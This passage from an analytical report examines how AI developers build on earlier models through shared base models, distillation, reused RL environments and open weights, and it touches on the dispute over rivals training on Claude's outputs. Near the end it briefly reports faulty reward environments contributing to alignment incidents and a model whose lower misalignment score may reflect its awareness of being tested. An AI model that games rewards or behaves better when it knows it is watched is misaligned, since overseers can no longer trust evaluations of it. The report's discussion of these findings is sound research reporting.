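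A frontier developer also rarely wants a larger copy of its last model. If it changes the tokenizer, the weights that represent individual tokens no longer match the new vocabulary. If it changes the architecture, the old layers may have no counterpart in the new design. No copying method would have turned an LSTM into a Transformer, and that change brought most of the efficiency gain in Gundlach and colleagues' study. Reusing an old model is also a problem when the developer has better data, which Patel and Han found contributed more than better model design. The old model has already learned from the worse data, and further training can reduce the influence of that data but not remove it.

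If better methods improve efficiency threefold a year, savings of 20 to 35 percent equal about two and a half to five months of that progress. A company that kept an outdated design for a year to reuse its weights could therefore lose more than it saved. The savings also apply mainly to pretraining. If final runs take about a tenth of a company's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, cutting their compute by 35 percent would reduce the total by only 3 to 4 percent. Reuse could save more if it also reduced the compute needed for experiments, for example by letting researchers test a new data mixture on an existing model. But a mixture that works well for continuing to train an old model may not be the best one for training a new model from scratch.

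## How companies already build on earlier models

The controlled tests of weight reuse were all run far below frontier scale, so evidence about frontier companies has to come from their releases, their statements and what outsiders can infer from both. There is little public evidence that the leading companies enlarge old models, as researchers did in those tests. But they often repeat post-training on an existing base model, and they use old models to generate training data for new ones.

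### One base model, several releases

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and o3 scores 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

OpenAI probably pretrained one base model and post-trained it more than once. The losses fit that explanation but don't prove it, because two separately trained models could easily end up 0.002 apart. GPT-4 and GPT-4o use different tokenizers and almost certainly have different base models, yet their losses are within about 0.01 of each other. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4o's base model a little further on new text before building o3.

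The case is stronger for three Anthropic models released over eight months. 机器之心 gives the same loss, 0.279, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the update known as Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index. The next table applies the same reasoning to other releases. The companies have not confirmed the inferences in its last column, which were made from outside.

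| Releases | Evidence | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3 | Losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902 | One base, perhaps with some extra training |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Loss of 0.279 for all three | One base |
| GPT-4.5 | Loss of 0.876, and a much higher price than GPT-4o | New, larger base |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | Conflicting | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 | Loss of 0.250 for both | Possibly one base |
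| GPT-5.5 | Press report of a full retraining | New base |
| Unreleased Claude model of August 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 | Losses of 0.238 and 0.237 | Possibly one base |
| GPT-6 Astra | Largest known training run | Probably a new base |

It is unclear whether OpenAI built the early GPT-5 models on an older base. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first "fully retrained" base since GPT-4.5. If so, every model OpenAI released between February 2025 and April 2026 was built on an older base. During that time, OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 147 with o3 to about 159 with GPT-5.4 Pro. But Sevilla and colleagues suspected that GPT-5.2 had a new base, and Mowshowitz sees the loss improving from GPT-5.3 onwards.

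The word "fully" may explain part of the conflict. A company can train an old base model on a lot of recent text, which lowers its loss and moves its knowledge cutoff later, without starting from random weights. If OpenAI did this for GPT-5.3, that would be continued pretraining at the frontier. But continued pretraining would not explain the apparently new architecture that Sevilla and colleagues noticed in GPT-5.2.

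GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 provide a second comparison like the one between GPT-4o and o3. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5's loss is similar to that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI never released as a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's index, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 on Epoch AI's. The two scales differ somewhat, and the Pro version uses extra compute for each answer. But GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, so most of the roughly 25-point gap probably comes from better post-training.

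### How far one base can go

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models improve when their base models do not. The analysis used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base on text newer than any of the models' knowledge cutoffs, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

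index = a + b × loss + c × release date

Ivanov estimated the constant c, the yearly gain between models with equally good bases, at 6.9 points (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52 percent of that pace (interval 35 to 75 percent) would remain if bases stopped improving. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material.

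The method compares different base models with equal losses rather than following one base model through several rounds of post-training. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models, especially if companies had no other way to improve.

Gains on an unchanged base can be much faster for a while. o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o in eleven months, or 24 points a year, but reasoning models arrived during that period. In the Claude Sonnet series, the ordinary update added 2.9 points and the first reasoning model added another 7.6. A company can introduce reasoning only once, so Ivanov's slower rate is probably a better guide to further gains on an old base.

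Sharing a base also saves less money as post-training grows. If pretraining costs P, each round of post-training costs R, and a company makes n releases from one base, then compared with pretraining every release separately

saving = (n − 1) × P / (n × (P + R))

| Post-training cost per release | Saving with three releases |
|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 66% |
| Equal to pretraining | 33% |
| Three times pretraining | 17% |

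The first row resembles the situation before reasoning models, and the lower rows are now more realistic.

### Old models as teachers and graders

A company can also transfer what an old model has learned without reusing its weights. In distillation in the strict sense, the new model learns to match the old model's probabilities for every possible next token:

L = −(q₁ × ln p₁ + q₂ × ln p₂ + …)

Each q is the old model's probability for one token, and each p is the new model's. Suppose the old model gives "rain" 60 percent, "snow" 30 percent and "hail" 10 percent after "Tomorrow we expect". Its written output contains only one of these words, perhaps "rain". Distillation in the strict sense also teaches the new model that snow was half as likely as rain, so each example carries more information.

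A company has these probabilities for all its own models. A rival that pays for access usually gets only the text, which is probably why Epoch AI says "distillation" is an inaccurate term for training on another company's outputs. Most people use the word for training on either probabilities or text.

Developers use distillation to make cheaper versions of their large models. GPT-5 mini scores 146 on the capabilities index (Epoch AI, *GPT-5 mini*), compared with 150 for GPT-5, released the same day. The difference is about three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they came from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, but mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

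Companies also use earlier models to write training text and grade answers that no program can check, though the new model then learns the grader's mistakes too. A company can do without much of this help, at least in pretraining. Microsoft AI, for example, excluded text written by language models from its pretraining data.

The compute for this work may not appear in the figures for the new model. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. GPT-6 Astra took more than 9 × 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in methods, but adds that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need enormous amounts of compute. If older Claude models wrote or graded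 much of the training material, the total for the final run could leave out much of their contribution to the new model.

### Code, training tasks and research findings

A company that trains a model from random weights still reuses most of what it learned from building earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the result of years of research and big bets in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. A new model can only benefit from years of work if the findings carry over from earlier projects.

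Software carries over less completely. In a conversation quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4. It had to change how the system tracked the run's state because the new run was larger. A company that increases its training compute severalfold may have to rebuild parts of its software even if the model's design stays the same.

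Companies can also reuse reinforcement learning tasks on any model that can attempt them. Developers call a task, along with its tools and scoring program, an environment, and Anthropic runs thousands of environments.

Training environments also become less useful as models improve. In DeepSeek's training method GRPO, a model attempts the same task several times, and the training program rewards each attempt according to how far it beats the group's average. If a model succeeds half the time, a group of eight attempts will nearly always contain both successes and failures. If it succeeds 95 percent of the time, all eight attempts succeed in about two thirds of the groups. Every attempt in those groups scores the same as the average, so the model learns nothing from them. The company therefore has to write harder environments.

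Reusing an environment to train the next model also carries over its faults, perhaps into a more capable system. Kaplan warns that heavy training can amplify even a single mistake in how an environment assigns rewards, and 机器之心 reports that faulty environments contributed to some recent alignment incidents.

An old model can also do some of the development work. Anthropic writes that companies increasingly use AI systems to build their next versions. This gives the leaders an advantage that rivals don't get by copying, because the leaders can use their best models before anyone else and run more copies of them.

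### Building on a rival's model

Several Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, the gap Epoch AI examined in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

A more efficient method narrows the gap between leading companies and their followers only if it helps the followers more. Epoch AI doubted that followers would gain more than leaders from inventing methods. Companies with little compute have a strong reason to look for more efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found some important ones. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Followers can copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can also copy the methods that followers publish.

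Training on a stronger model's outputs helps trailing companies more than leaders, because the leaders have no stronger rival to learn from. DeepSeek tested this approach by training several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on outputs from its own reasoning model, R1. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
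|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 after training on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation looks far better in the MATH column than in the other two. The smallest model keeps 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, it scores less than nine points above guessing. MATH is too easy to show what the smaller models lost. Epoch AI likewise found that models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, but several orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score.

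Transferring the skills themselves takes very little compute. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion weights on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations (6 × 32 billion × 4 billion), while training R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴, or about 5,000 times as many. But the first figure excludes the compute Alibaba had already used to pretrain Qwen2.5. The experiment therefore builds on both R1 and Qwen2.5, which come from different companies.

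Epoch AI gave more weight to evidence from a wider range of benchmarks. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of several improvements in its training, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. The other main evidence comes from OpenAI's mini models, but their saving is in the number of weights rather than training tokens, and it isn't clear how much compute either kind of saving represents.

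Epoch AI concluded from this evidence, which it calls patchy, that distillation can make a follower's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. If the compute went four times as far, a tenfold compute gap would in effect shrink to 2.5-fold.

The saving also depends on the follower's goal, and can be very large for a narrow skill but much smaller for a model meant to match the leader at everything. Distilled models may do better on well-known benchmarks than in general use. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many environments. A follower therefore still has to build environments and pay for the model's trial and error, which are now among the most expensive parts of development.

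### The dispute over Claude's outputs

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what developers have needed to distill R1. That averages about 7,700 tokens for each of the 13 million exchanges Anthropic alleges, which would fit long programming sessions better than short questions. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

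Outsiders can't check most of this. Even complete records of the traffic would show only what MiniMax received, not how much of it the company used in training or what difference that made. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because a rival that learns from Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of Anthropic's research for the price of using the model.

By November 2026, the dispute had become part of a wider conflict over access. That month, The Business Times described a crackdown on distillation, together with American chip restrictions, as a threat to Chinese developers. Suspicious accounts are difficult to block when ordinary customers also send millions of requests. A company can hide some of a model's reasoning from rivals by showing users only a summary. It can also keep its best models to itself or offer them only to selected customers.

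Keeping a model private gives the most protection but loses the most sales. No rival can train on the outputs of Anthropic's best unreleased model. The model can help with research inside the company, but it earns nothing from customers while it stays private.

### Open weights as a shared base

Any developer can post-train an open-weight model, so many can build on one pretraining run without an agreement between them. In practice, the company that releases the model pays for the whole run. It may benefit if outside researchers improve the model or build useful software around it, which was one of Mark Zuckerberg's arguments for open models in July 2024.

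Meta has since moved away from that position. Its staff reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta had intended to release with open weights, in favour of a closed model. Reports then described its next model, code-named Avocado, as closed. By April 2026, Meta apparently planned to offer open versions of its new models "eventually". Alibaba, whose Qwen models have been the starting point for many others, has also shown signs of preferring closed releases.

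Other companies have become more open. After DeepSeek released R1's weights, several Chinese developers published theirs too, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason. The supply of open base models therefore depends on decisions by a few companies, and these can change from one model to the next. A start-up that relies on free base models could get the next one late or not at all.

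An open base model is less useful to a company that wants to lead. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by a roughly constant interval. Ivanov estimates that about half of the progress in open models came from better bases, so a developer that kept using an old base would miss that half, however good its post-training was.

### Why the leaders still pretrain from scratch

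In 2025 the leading companies relied on older or smaller base models partly because they lacked the compute to do otherwise. Transformer describes a trade-off between using compute for pretraining, post-training and serving customers, which at the time worked against larger pretraining runs. Companies also didn't have enough chips in one place for a big run, though OpenAI could have released a much larger GPT-5 if it had waited another year. Larger pretraining runs returned in 2026 as the companies got more compute, which suggests that they had relied on old base models because compute was scarce rather than because they preferred to.

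Running cost is another reason for that choice, as GPT-4.5 shows. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for it, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. A model that expensive to run is a poor base for reinforcement learning, which requires the model to produce huge numbers of attempts.

New chips can change that calculation. A model runs fastest when its weights fit in the memory of a group of closely linked chips. A server with eight Nvidia H100s has about 0.6 terabytes of memory, while Nvidia's newer 72-chip systems have about 14. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs a terabyte for the weights alone. That is too much for the older server but only a small part of the newer system's memory. Once a company has enough of the new systems, it can sell a larger model at a reasonable price.

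Larger base models may also be easier to make safe. Kaplan published results for four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls these results preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain its lower score.

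None of this strictly requires a company to start from random weights unless it also changes the architecture or the tokenizer, and even then it could use the old model as a teacher. If it keeps both, it can decide whether to start from scratch based on cost and quality.

Cost is a weaker reason to reuse old weights than it may seem. On the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $220 million. Reusing old weights might save a third of that, or roughly $75 million, if the savings seen in small experiments held at this scale. That is less than 1 percent of the $9.74 billion Anthropic spent on research and development in the first half of 2026. If starting afresh made the finished model slightly better, the improvement could easily be worth more than the saving.

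Reusing an old model can also fail. Suppose growing one costs 80 percent as much as a fresh run, in line with InfiX AI's result, and a company whose attempt fails must then pay for the fresh run too. Growth then saves money on average only if it fails less than 20 percent of the time, even ignoring the months lost. Epoch AI suggests that companies with very large training runs may tend to keep to proven recipes because their failures cost so much more. Outsiders can't tell whether a company avoids reuse because of this risk or out of habit. The company could test whether its caution is justified by growing one of its mid-sized models and comparing it with a fresh one, at a small fraction of the cost of a frontier run.

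Anthropic may soon have a practical reason to get more out of its existing base models. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into alignment research and the security of its weights. It can still post-train the models it has in the meantime. Kaplan expects any lasting limit on pretraining to lead developers to use smaller, cheaper base models with much more reinforcement learning.
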